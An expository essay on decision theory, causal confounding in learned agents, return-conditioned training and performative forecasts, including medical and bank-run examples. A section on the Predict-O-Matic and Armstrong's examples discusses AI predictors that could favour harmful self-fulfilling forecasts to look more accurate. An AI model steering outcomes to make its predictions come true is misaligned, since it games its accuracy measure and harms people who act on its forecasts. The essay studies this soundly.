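Critics can object that Alice has already seen the card. She will play only once, and she is giving up 25 cents to do better in a game that she knows she isn't playing. A defender can reply that an agent that makes this exception will make it every time, and that Bob will know it. Causal decision theorists don't need to deny the value of commitment. A programmer who expects a predictor to read the agent's code before filling the boxes has an ordinary causal reason to write code that takes one box, because writing it causes the predictor to put in the million. The theories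 disagree about an agent that never made such a commitment and now faces boxes that are already full. (Some safety researchers would instead give an agent a decision theory that is wrong on purpose, so that it ignores certain facts about its situation.)

Updateless decision theory also has the problem of logical counterfactuals. To evaluate a policy, the agent must know what else would change if it had that policy. The answer seems clear for an exact copy of the agent. For a merely similar agent, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the first agent's control over it should fall sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to calculate that control.

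If a predictor tells the agent its forecast, the agent can adopt a policy of doing the opposite, and then no announced forecast will be correct. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that full information about a free agent may not always be enough to predict its choice, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. If the agent tends to do what it hears predicted, the predictor can steer it by choosing which forecast to announce.

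Demski and Garrabrant regard foresight as the deeper difficulty. The earlier self can choose the best policy only if it can imagine every situation the agent might meet. But a real agent is much smaller than the world and keeps encountering possibilities it had never considered. Its earlier self had no view about those, so at some point the agent has to decide using what it knows now.

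## Learned models that mistake their own actions for evidence

A trained model can treat its own choices as evidence even if nobody intended it to. Engineers record what people do when they drive, play chess or answer questions, and train a model to predict the next action. They then carry out the predicted action, add it to the record, and have the model predict the next one. For example, a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can be used this way to play chess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

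In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The people in the recordings know where the prize is and always open that box. The recordings show which box they opened and what they found, but not what they knew. A model trained on them learns, correctly, that people open each box half the time and always find the prize.

The model gives each box a probability of 50%, so it picks one at random, say the left. It then treats that choice as if a demonstrator had made it. A demonstrator would have opened the left box only if the prize was there, so the model's probability that the prize is on the left jumps from 50% to 100%. It would have become just as certain of the right box if it had picked that one, yet half the time the box it picks contains a frog instead of the prize.

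The prize's location is a confounder because it influences both which box a demonstrator opens and what the demonstrator finds. Someone watching should therefore treat the demonstrator's choice as evidence of where the prize is. But the location had no influence on the model's random pick. That pick is an intervention, so the probability that the picked box holds the prize should stay at 50%.

Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the choice, and o for what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating are

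conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to one. The formulas differ only in P(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator would make this choice if the prize were at θ. For the left box, this is 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, which is where the false certainty comes from. If the model opens the left box and sees a frog, intervening correctly puts the prize on the right. Conditioning gives 0/0, because no demonstrator ever found a frog.

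Ortega and colleagues also try a more random case, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that conditions on its own choices becomes more confident in an arm every time it loses on it. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is the best arm, a loss on it is a third as likely as it would be otherwise, but the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull it. The model multiplies these two ratios and raises its probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 33%. A model that treats its choice as an intervention updates only on the loss, and its probability falls to about 8%.

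The model settled on the best arm in one of three twenty-pull runs when it conditioned on its own actions. It pulled the same wrong arm 19 times in another run and ended on a different wrong arm in the third. In three runs where it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several arms and was pulling the best one almost every time by the end.

Language models make similar mistakes on such machines. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) describes agents that usually committed to one of two arms after a few pulls, even when both paid the same. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models kept repeating the most frequent action in their history even when it paid badly. A model with 27 billion parameters avoided this, but relied too much on whichever arm had paid best so far. Training on these games doesn't necessarily help. The trained agents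 in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) stopped exploring sooner than the original model. Self-delusion would cause models to repeat their earlier actions, but so would a tendency to copy earlier text. Showing a model the same history twice, described once as its own random picks and once as an expert's, could help distinguish these causes.

The same mechanism may contribute to the false statements that language models make. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who the author is, so the model takes its own guess as evidence and continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

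Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on its own actions can harm a model only if there are hidden confounders, which here means things the demonstrators knew that the model cannot see. If the model could see which box held the prize, its choice would add no information. The harm is also negligible if the observations reveal nearly everything the demonstrators knew, which Ortega and colleagues think is true in many practical domains.

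### Removing the delusion

A program with an explicit formula can leave out P(a | θ). A neural network trained to predict the next action has no such factor to delete, so the problem has to be fixed in training. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model predicts what an expert would do, then samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows θ, then states what they would have done. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's answer a low probability, but the history continues with the model's own action. Because the model chose that action without access to θ, the action carries no information about θ, and the model learns not to treat it as evidence. For observations, training is ordinary: the model predicts them and is penalised for error. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way treats its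 past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

This requires an expert who is available throughout training. If there are only recordings, the model will sometimes choose a different action from the recorded one, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because the person in it may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues call this an open problem. More recordings would not solve it, and someone has to supply hypotheses about what the demonstrators knew. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to automate part of this in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, using a language-model planner that infers confounders in its environment and tests planned actions by counterfactual intervention. They report better generalisation in an open-world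 environment.

Another remedy is to train the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The model first learned from recordings of experts who knew the whole code, but part of the code changed from game to game, so the model could not learn that part. When it flipped the last switches at random, it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. Retraining the model on its own games cut the gap between the predicted and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The model still found the code about as often as before (17.1% of the time after retraining, compared with 16.3% before), because retraining could not give it the experts' knowledge.

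Developers already train language-model assistants on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces the problem. Their experiments used only small models and simple games.

### Copying the lucky

Engineers can also train a model on actions labelled with the total reward that followed, then prompt it for actions associated with a high reward. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. This method can fail even without a confounder.

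Suppose 1,000 people choose a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and another 1,000 choose $10 in cash. The odds and prizes come from an example in *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022).

| Choice | People | Received $100 | Received $10 | Received nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 | $1 |
| Cash | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $10 |

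Everyone who received $100 had chosen a ticket, so a model asked for an action that goes with $100 will always choose the ticket, and will receive $1 on average. The records contain the true effect of each choice, but the model was asked for P(action | reward), which describes what winners chose. A planner needs the average reward under do(action). Conditioning on $100 assumes that the draw will go well, but the model controls only the choice.

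Asking for a modest reward doesn't always help. In an example from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. A third of the recorded cases with a reward of 1 come from this gamble and two thirds from the safe action. Asked for a reward of 1, the model copies these proportions and averages

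⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

More data would not change the result. Paster and colleagues note that these models are usually tested in environments with little or no randomness, such as Atari games, which hid the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment.

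To fix this, Paster and colleagues sort the recorded cases into groups that reflect what people did but not how chance events turned out, then replace each person's reward with the group's average. All 1,000 ticket buyers get the label $1, so a model asked for $10 takes the cash. In longer games the groups are less obvious, so one neural network assigns them while a second predicts the environment's next state. Training penalises the first network whenever its groupings improve the second's predictions. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average score, the method raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

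Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average reward, and a model asked for that average will mix them. They let the model condition on a richer description of the future, z, but require that z carry no information about chance events:

MI(r_t ; z | history, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1} ; z | history, a_t) = 0

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Here r_t is the next reward, s_{t+1} the next state and a_t the current action.

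Neither method removes confounding. Given the hospital's files without severity, a model asked for the lower death rate would still withhold the treatment.

A model that copies winners can also misjudge its own later choices. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond later pick a heart and lose. A model that copies winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would pick diamonds on the remaining turns.

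Retraining solves the problem here. If the model learns from its own winning games, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that for games with only a win or a loss, repeated retraining leads to the best policy. Retraining would not help with the lottery, because nobody ever gets $100 by taking the cash.

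### Must a capable agent know what its actions cause?

An agent that reliably achieves many different goals can't be badly wrong about what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The agent is given goals of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

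From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate the probability P that an action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points for n = 51 and 3.3 points for n = 501.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must press it 100 times. The agent succeeds if it turns left first and the door opens at most k times, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than k times. A good agent turns right when k is low and left when k is high, and it switches near k = 70. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from where the agent switches, without asking it for a forecast.

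Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and, when δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

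The theorem assumes the agent is already competent, so it doesn't show whether training on recordings will produce such an agent. The model that guessed between two boxes isn't a counterexample, even though it was wrong about its chance of finding the prize, because a model with such beliefs would fail many of the goals. In the original version, the agent also sees the whole state, which rules out a confounder hidden from it. Richens and colleagues add two limits. Finding the information in an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can also achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, which it may need to know if the environment changes.

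### Planners that simulate candidate actions

Many developers directly train an *action-conditioned world model*, which predicts what the environment will do next from the history so far and a possible action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes versions made from language models, in which an agent chooses the action and a second model predicts the response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one such model.

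As with the hospital's records, these predictions describe the effects of actions only if the training data have no hidden confounders. *WhatIf* (2026) proves this for robots that handle objects, under the usual further assumptions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that hidden confounders can mislead agents built from several interacting modules.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a causal graph helps when there is no such confounding. Madapathi generated five artificial systems with 10 variables and two with 20, and trained models on 10,000 steps in which a randomly chosen variable was often set to a random value. A planner received six candidate actions and used a model to simulate each for three steps. It discarded any action predicted to push a safety variable past a threshold, then chose the remaining action predicted to improve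 a goal variable most. If none remained, it did nothing.

One model learned a causal graph and a separate equation for each variable. The others learned to predict the system as a whole. Madapathi scored each planner by its rate of safety violations v:

(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)

A score of 0 matches a planner that knows the true equations, and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

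| Variables | Each action sets | Causal model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one variable | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | two variables | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 | one variable | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 | two variables | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row is within the noise. The advantage was clearest for actions on two variables at once, which never occurred in training. A model with a separate equation for each variable can combine effects it learned one at a time.

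An explicit do-operator helped the causal model very little. When the model had to learn that an action sets a variable, its score worsened only from 0.25 to 0.26 (lower is better). Imposing this rule helped the other models more, with one improving from 0.49 to 0.38. The best scores in the last column already include the imposed rule.

The same causal design did worse than every alternative when it had to learn its own internal variables, scoring 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger. An instruction to set the system's third variable changed the model's third internal variable, but training had not made the two correspond.

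Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the causal model reduced violations 36-fold. That model had learned a graph with no arrows. In the old test, the unsafe actions set variables to values outside the training range, which one rival handled badly. With values inside the range, that rival's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The new results are more modest and more credible, but they come from artificial systems that match the causal model's assumptions, and none involve language models.

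Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested three open language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in a text-based household. For each candidate action, the model wrote a prediction of what it would see next, then rated the action with that prediction in its context. Over 1,590 decisions, the predictions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Replacing them with each action's true outcome raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models could use good predictions but did not produce them.

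The smallest model predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, it was already at a bin where it had seen the CD it needed. It predicted that going to that same bin would let it find the CD, and rated this useless move above picking the CD up. The larger models made this error about a quarter of the time, but most of the impossible actions they recognised were ones they would have avoided anyway.

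Over whole tasks, however, the notes did help. One model's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with true outcomes (88.8%). Accurate predictions don't explain the gain, because when the model went somewhere new expecting to find the object it needed, the object was missing two thirds of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised the success rate to 87.3%. Most of the benefit of simulating actions could therefore have come from reminding that model of what it already knew, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that an agent has learned what its actions cause.

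## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

An agent that simulates its options can keep its predictions private, but publishing a prediction is an action, and people may respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app used after a concert. If the app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home, enough drivers may take that road to jam it. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*, a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that perform the act they name, such as "I apologize."

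Normally a forecast is correct if it equals the true probability. But the true probability of a jam depends on what the app announces, so the definition has to take the announcement into account. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct if

F = P(Y | do(F))

where do(F) is the act of publishing F. Mathematicians call such an F a *fixed point*, because feeding it into the public's response gives the same F back.

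The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he illustrated it with an invented bank run and applied it mainly to racial discrimination. A *self-defeating* prophecy leads people to act in ways that make it false. If people react to every published forecast, it isn't obvious that anyone can publish a correct one. A forecaster can adjust for the reaction, but people will then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

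### When a correct forecast exists

Boeken and colleagues give a simple example in which no forecast is correct. A disease outbreak is certain unless officials order social distancing, which is certain to prevent it. Officials order distancing if the published probability of an outbreak is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%.

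In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls, showed that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). For a single probability, let R(F) be the probability of the outcome once the forecast F is public. The gap R(F) − F cannot be negative at F = 0 or positive at F = 1. If R has no jumps, the gap must be zero at some value of F, and that forecast is correct. For forecasts over several outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the epidemic example, R drops from 100% to 0% as the forecast passes 50%, so the gap jumps from plus 50 points to minus 50 without ever being zero, and no public forecast is correct.

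If officials respond less mechanically, a correct forecast exists again. Suppose they order distancing with a probability equal to the forecast. Then R(F) = 1 − F, and 50% is correct. A forecaster who starts at 80% and keeps adjusting will never reach 50%, because publishing 80% makes the true figure 20%, and publishing 20% makes it 80% again. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 theorem to depend on such adjustments converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it, because the correct forecast exists whether or not a series of adjustments leads to it.

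The correct forecast can be very hard to find. Suppose the probability that officials act to prevent an outbreak rises in a straight line from zero at a forecast of 49% to one at a forecast of 51%. The correct forecast is still 50%, but publishing 49.5% makes an outbreak 75% likely, so missing the correct forecast by half a point produces an error of about 25 points. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters must know the whole response to a forecast, including how much people believe them, and so may never discover the correct one. A correct forecast may not exist in realistic settings either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

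A correct forecast may not lead to the best outcome. If officials act with a probability equal to the forecast probability of an outbreak, publishing the correct forecast of 50% leads to an outbreak half the time. Publishing 100% prevents every outbreak, which makes the forecast completely wrong. A health ministry would prefer the second result, but officials might stop acting on the warnings if they noticed that the predicted outbreaks never happened.

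### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the figure is above 50%, frightened depositors make a run 98% likely. If it is 50% or lower, a run is 10% likely. Both 98% and 10% are then correct. (The response jumps here too. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but one can exist without it.)

Publishing a forecast of 98% instead of 10% raises the probability of a run by 88 percentage points, but the newspaper's forecasting record would not reveal this effect. If the newspaper published 98% for a hundred such banks, about 98 would suffer runs, and readers would conclude that it was very good at forecasting them.

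A common way to judge a forecaster is by squared error, (F − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a correct forecast the expected error is

F · (1 − F)² + (1 − F) · F² = F · (1 − F)

The expected squared error is 0.0196 for a correct forecast of 98% and 0.09 for a correct forecast of 10%, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy prefers the run. Among correct forecasts, the one furthest from 50% always has the lowest expected squared error, because outcomes are easiest to predict when they are nearly certain.

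Accuracy is also a poor guide in the epidemic. If officials act only on forecasts above 50%, a forecast of exactly 50% has the lowest possible squared error, 0.25, but officials do nothing and the outbreak happens. A forecast of 51% leads them to act and prevent the outbreak, though its squared error is slightly higher, at 0.26.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank whose depositors respond smoothly:

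R(F) = F − 1.5 · (F − 0.1) · (F − 0.6) · (F − 0.9)

Here the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so between those two, accuracy gives no reason to prefer a calm public to a panicking one. The 60% forecast is fragile. Publishing 70% makes a run 71.8% likely and publishing 50% makes it 47.6% likely, so a forecaster who misses 60% and keeps correcting will drift towards 90% or 10%. (With a smooth response, the forecast with the lowest expected error is usually not exactly correct, which is a problem for anyone designing a scoring rule.)

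Discussing technology executives' predictions for AI, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that predictions become self-fulfilling only if people believe them and act accordingly. This is a good reason not to buy a product merely because its maker calls it inevitable. It is less help to a depositor deciding whether to ignore the newspaper's forecast. She may think the forecast is nonsense and still need to withdraw her money because she expects other depositors to believe it.

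Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a jam, "hermits". If everyone in a group is a tracker, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not, because the outcome depends on what people come to expect, and an announcement that everyone believes settles their expectations. With enough hermits, the group tends towards a particular outcome on its own. If forecasters can predict that outcome privately, they can also publish a correct forecast, even without knowing how much people will believe it.

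### Would a predictor choose the harmful forecast?

In 2019 Abram Demski wrote a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built to forecast as accurately as possible. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. The fear in the story is that such a machine will come to favour forecasts that make the world easier to forecast, as the 98% forecast does for the bank, even though its makers gave it no goal besides accuracy.

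Whether a forecaster learns to make self-fulfilling forecasts depends on how its developers train it. Suppose a company tries two versions of a forecaster in different towns. One announces a 98% chance of a run on every bank, the other announces 10%, and the company keeps the version with the lower error. It will keep the one that starts bank runs, although neither version understands or intends anything.

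Many training methods work differently, by treating the recorded outcomes as given and moving the forecasts towards them. A machine that announces 10% then sees runs in a tenth of cases and has nothing to correct. A machine that announces 98% has nothing to correct either. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead, under suitable conditions, to correct or nearly correct forecasts. Which one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, and they do not seek out the most predictable outcome. They can still end at 98%. (What happens when developers retrain a model again and again on the results of its own forecasts is a question in its own right.)

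The machine doesn't need a detailed understanding of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic whose only information about itself is that its predictions always seem to come true. It could then treat its own upcoming announcement of a run as evidence that there will be one, much as the model in the two-box game treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize was.

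Stuart Armstrong, who has written on using predictive AI safely, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks you to predict how much he will give. He will give £1 less than you predict, but never less than zero, so the only correct prediction is £0. If he instead gave £1 more than you predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction would be £2,000,000. In both cases, the amount on the original cheque doesn't affect the correct prediction.

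This works because the donor follows the prediction pound for pound. Let D be the gift he would have made without a prediction. Suppose that each extra pound in your prediction P adds b pounds to the gift, and that he then subtracts £1:

gift = D + b · (P − D) − 1

The prediction is correct when P = D − 1/(1 − b), which is £2 below the original cheque if b is 0.5 and £100 below if b is 0.99. The correct prediction moves arbitrarily far from D only as b approaches 1. When people respond smoothly and only partially, there is only one correct forecast, and it stays fairly close to what would have happened anyway.

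Armstrong finds the donor implausible and worries more about predictions that give people new ideas. In one example, the owner of a firm that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system for next year's profit, and the answer is zero. The owner concludes that the system has predicted a disaster and closes the firm, so the profit is zero. The owner's response to the forecast isn't smooth, because the forecast leads him to do something he would not otherwise have considered.

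To produce that answer, a system would have to consider forecasts far from the obvious one and work out how the owner would react to each, or learn from long experience which surprising answers come true. A program that only extrapolates past profits would predict about $100,000. A forecast can also change the outcome only if someone reads it, so some researchers would score a predictor only on forecasts that nobody sees. The incentive in Demski's story exists when a predictor's makers select it by the accuracy of its published forecasts. Other predictors could still make a harmful self-fulfilling forecast, but their training does not favour it.

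### A medical model that looks better because it does harm

Hospitals often respond to a forecast with a written rule, such as "treat if the predicted risk is above 10%", which applies whether or not anyone finds the forecast convincing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and continues treatment only for patients with a good prediction. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they were the ones benefiting from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

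In an example with invented numbers, radiotherapy does not change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 (treated) | 60 (treated) |
| Fast | 100 | 40 (treated) | 20 (untreated) |

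The AUC is the usual measure of how well a model distinguishes patients who survive from those who die. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor gets a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the table, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 while the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80. Withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups, which made the ranking look better.

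Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where either everyone or no one got the treatment before and the new rule depends on one yes-or-no feature of the patient. In their simulations it did not require extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a hospital begins giving an effective drug to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. Their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls, and the hospital may withdraw a model that was saving lives. In the simple setting, only one group's treatment changes, so the hospital can tell whether the model helped from its earlier practice and whether the AUC rose or fell.

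| Earlier practice | Patients treated under the new rule | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Another common check is *calibration*, which means, for example, that 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model fails this check after deployment, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% of them now live. It would also fail if its deployment had raised their survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

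Retraining the model on the new records would hide the harm. It would predict 20% survival for fast tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% of those patients would survive. That forecast is a fixed point, and both its AUC and its calibration would look good. If the hospital's threshold had been 30% instead of 50%, the original prediction of 40% would also have been correct, because those patients would have kept their treatment. The hospital, like the bank, would then have had two possible forecasts that were each correct if used, and using the 40% forecast would have saved 20 more of every hundred patients with fast tumours.

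Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance, so they would miss this kind of harm. They recommend trials that randomise which caregivers get the model, and models that predict the outcome under each treatment. For fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

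### Forecasting conditionally on the response

The same idea helps with other performative forecasts. A forecaster can publish a separate probability, P(Y | A = a), for each way a that people might respond. International climate reports do this when they project temperatures under different emissions scenarios. In the epidemic, the conditional forecast is a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and 0% with it. Officials read this and order distancing, which prevents the outbreak, and both figures are still correct.

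Boeken and colleagues call the target Y | A *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

in every causal model under consideration. In other words, once the response is fixed, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. P(Y | A) is then the only correct conditional forecast, so the forecaster cannot choose between a calm one and an alarming one. It also doesn't matter whether the response is continuous.

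Their Theorem 1 concerns what one can conclude from a causal graph of the forecast, the response and the outcome. It states that four conditions are equivalent:

1. In every model that fits the graph, some conditional forecast is correct for all the responses that could occur once it is public.
2. In every such model, some conditional forecast is correct for all responses, including those that would never occur.
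3. The target is forecast-invariant in every such model.
4. The response blocks every path in the graph from the forecast to the outcome.

If the response blocks every path, the standard rules for the do-operator imply invariance, and P(Y | A) is the correct forecast. For the converse, Boeken and colleagues construct a new epidemic in which some path bypasses the response. Through this path, the forecast determines which of two different distributions, P₀ or P₁, the outcome follows. The outcome follows P₀ if the forecaster announces P₁ for any response, and P₁ otherwise, so no conditional forecast is correct. A graph with an open path therefore cannot guarantee a correct forecast, though a particular system with such a path may still have one, as the bank did.

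A real epidemic may well have such a path. Suppose residents also read the forecast, and they stay at home voluntarily if it puts the chance of an outbreak without an official order above 50%. The forecast for "no order" is then self-defeating, just as the original forecast was. The forecaster could condition on how much people mix instead of on the order, but officials do not directly control that. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with loans. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Conditioning the prediction on the interest rate accounts for this effect, but customers may also change their financial habits to get a better score.

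A confounder can cause a different problem, in which no forecast conditional on an action is correct. Suppose half of new strains are dangerous, and officials learn which kind they face from a confidential laboratory report. With distancing, dangerous strains cause an outbreak 40% of the time and mild ones never do. After a reassuring forecast, officials order distancing only for dangerous strains, so outbreaks follow 40% of their orders. After an alarming forecast, they order it for every strain, so outbreaks follow 20% of their orders. The probability of an outbreak given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects outbreaks only through the officials. If they regard any figure above 30% as alarming, no forecast for the distancing case is correct. Conditioning on the report as well would solve the problem, provided the forecaster can see it.

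Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that instead used forecast periods so short that new health measures could hardly affect the result.

Conditioning helps little with the bank, because the depositors' response is what the newspaper wants to forecast. It could report that the bank will fail if half the depositors withdraw their money, and this might be true whatever it published. But each depositor wants to know whether the others will withdraw. A regulator deciding whether to guarantee deposits could use forecasts of a run with and without the guarantee, but if depositors saw that a run was likely without it, they might start one before the regulator had decided.

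Even when the method works, part of the forecast may never be tested. Officials who see a forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it will always order distancing, so they never learn whether the 100% was right. A forecast of 60% without distancing would have led to the same decision and the same outcomes. Officials need both figures to be right, but the outcomes can test only the 0%. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish *observational* correctness, which covers responses that can occur once the forecast is public, from *counterfactual* correctness, which covers responses that cannot.

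## Feedback loops between predictions, responses and new data

Many forecasting systems run in a cycle. The system makes predictions, people act on them, and developers use the results to train the next version. A causal graph can't contain a cycle, but one can still draw this loop by giving every variable a date:

model₁ → responses₁ → outcomes₁ → model₂ → responses₂ → outcomes₂ → …

Each round's model influences that round's outcomes, which influence the next round's model, so nothing causes itself. We can then ask what the outcomes in any round would have been if the developers had never deployed the system.

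Suppose a website publishes the average fee for an hour of tutoring. Before the website existed, tutors charged $10 on average. Now that they can see the published figure, they charge $10 plus half of it. Each month the website replaces its figure with the previous month's average fee.

| Month | Published figure | Average fee | Forecast error | Effect of the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
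| 2 | $15.00 | $17.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| 3 | $17.50 | $18.75 | $1.25 | $8.75 |
| Eventually | $20.00 | $20.00 | $0 | $10.00 |

The website's effect on the price of tutoring is the average fee minus the $10 that tutors would have charged without the website. This effect grows every month while the forecast improves. When the forecast is exactly right, the website has doubled the price.

If tutors instead charge $10 plus 1.2 times the published figure, the average fee is $22 in the first month, $36.40 in the second and $53.68 in the third, and it keeps rising. In general, if tutors respond to a published figure θ by charging 10 + bθ, the correct figure is 10/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b. With b = 1.2, the only correct figure is −$50, and each retraining moves the published figure further from it.

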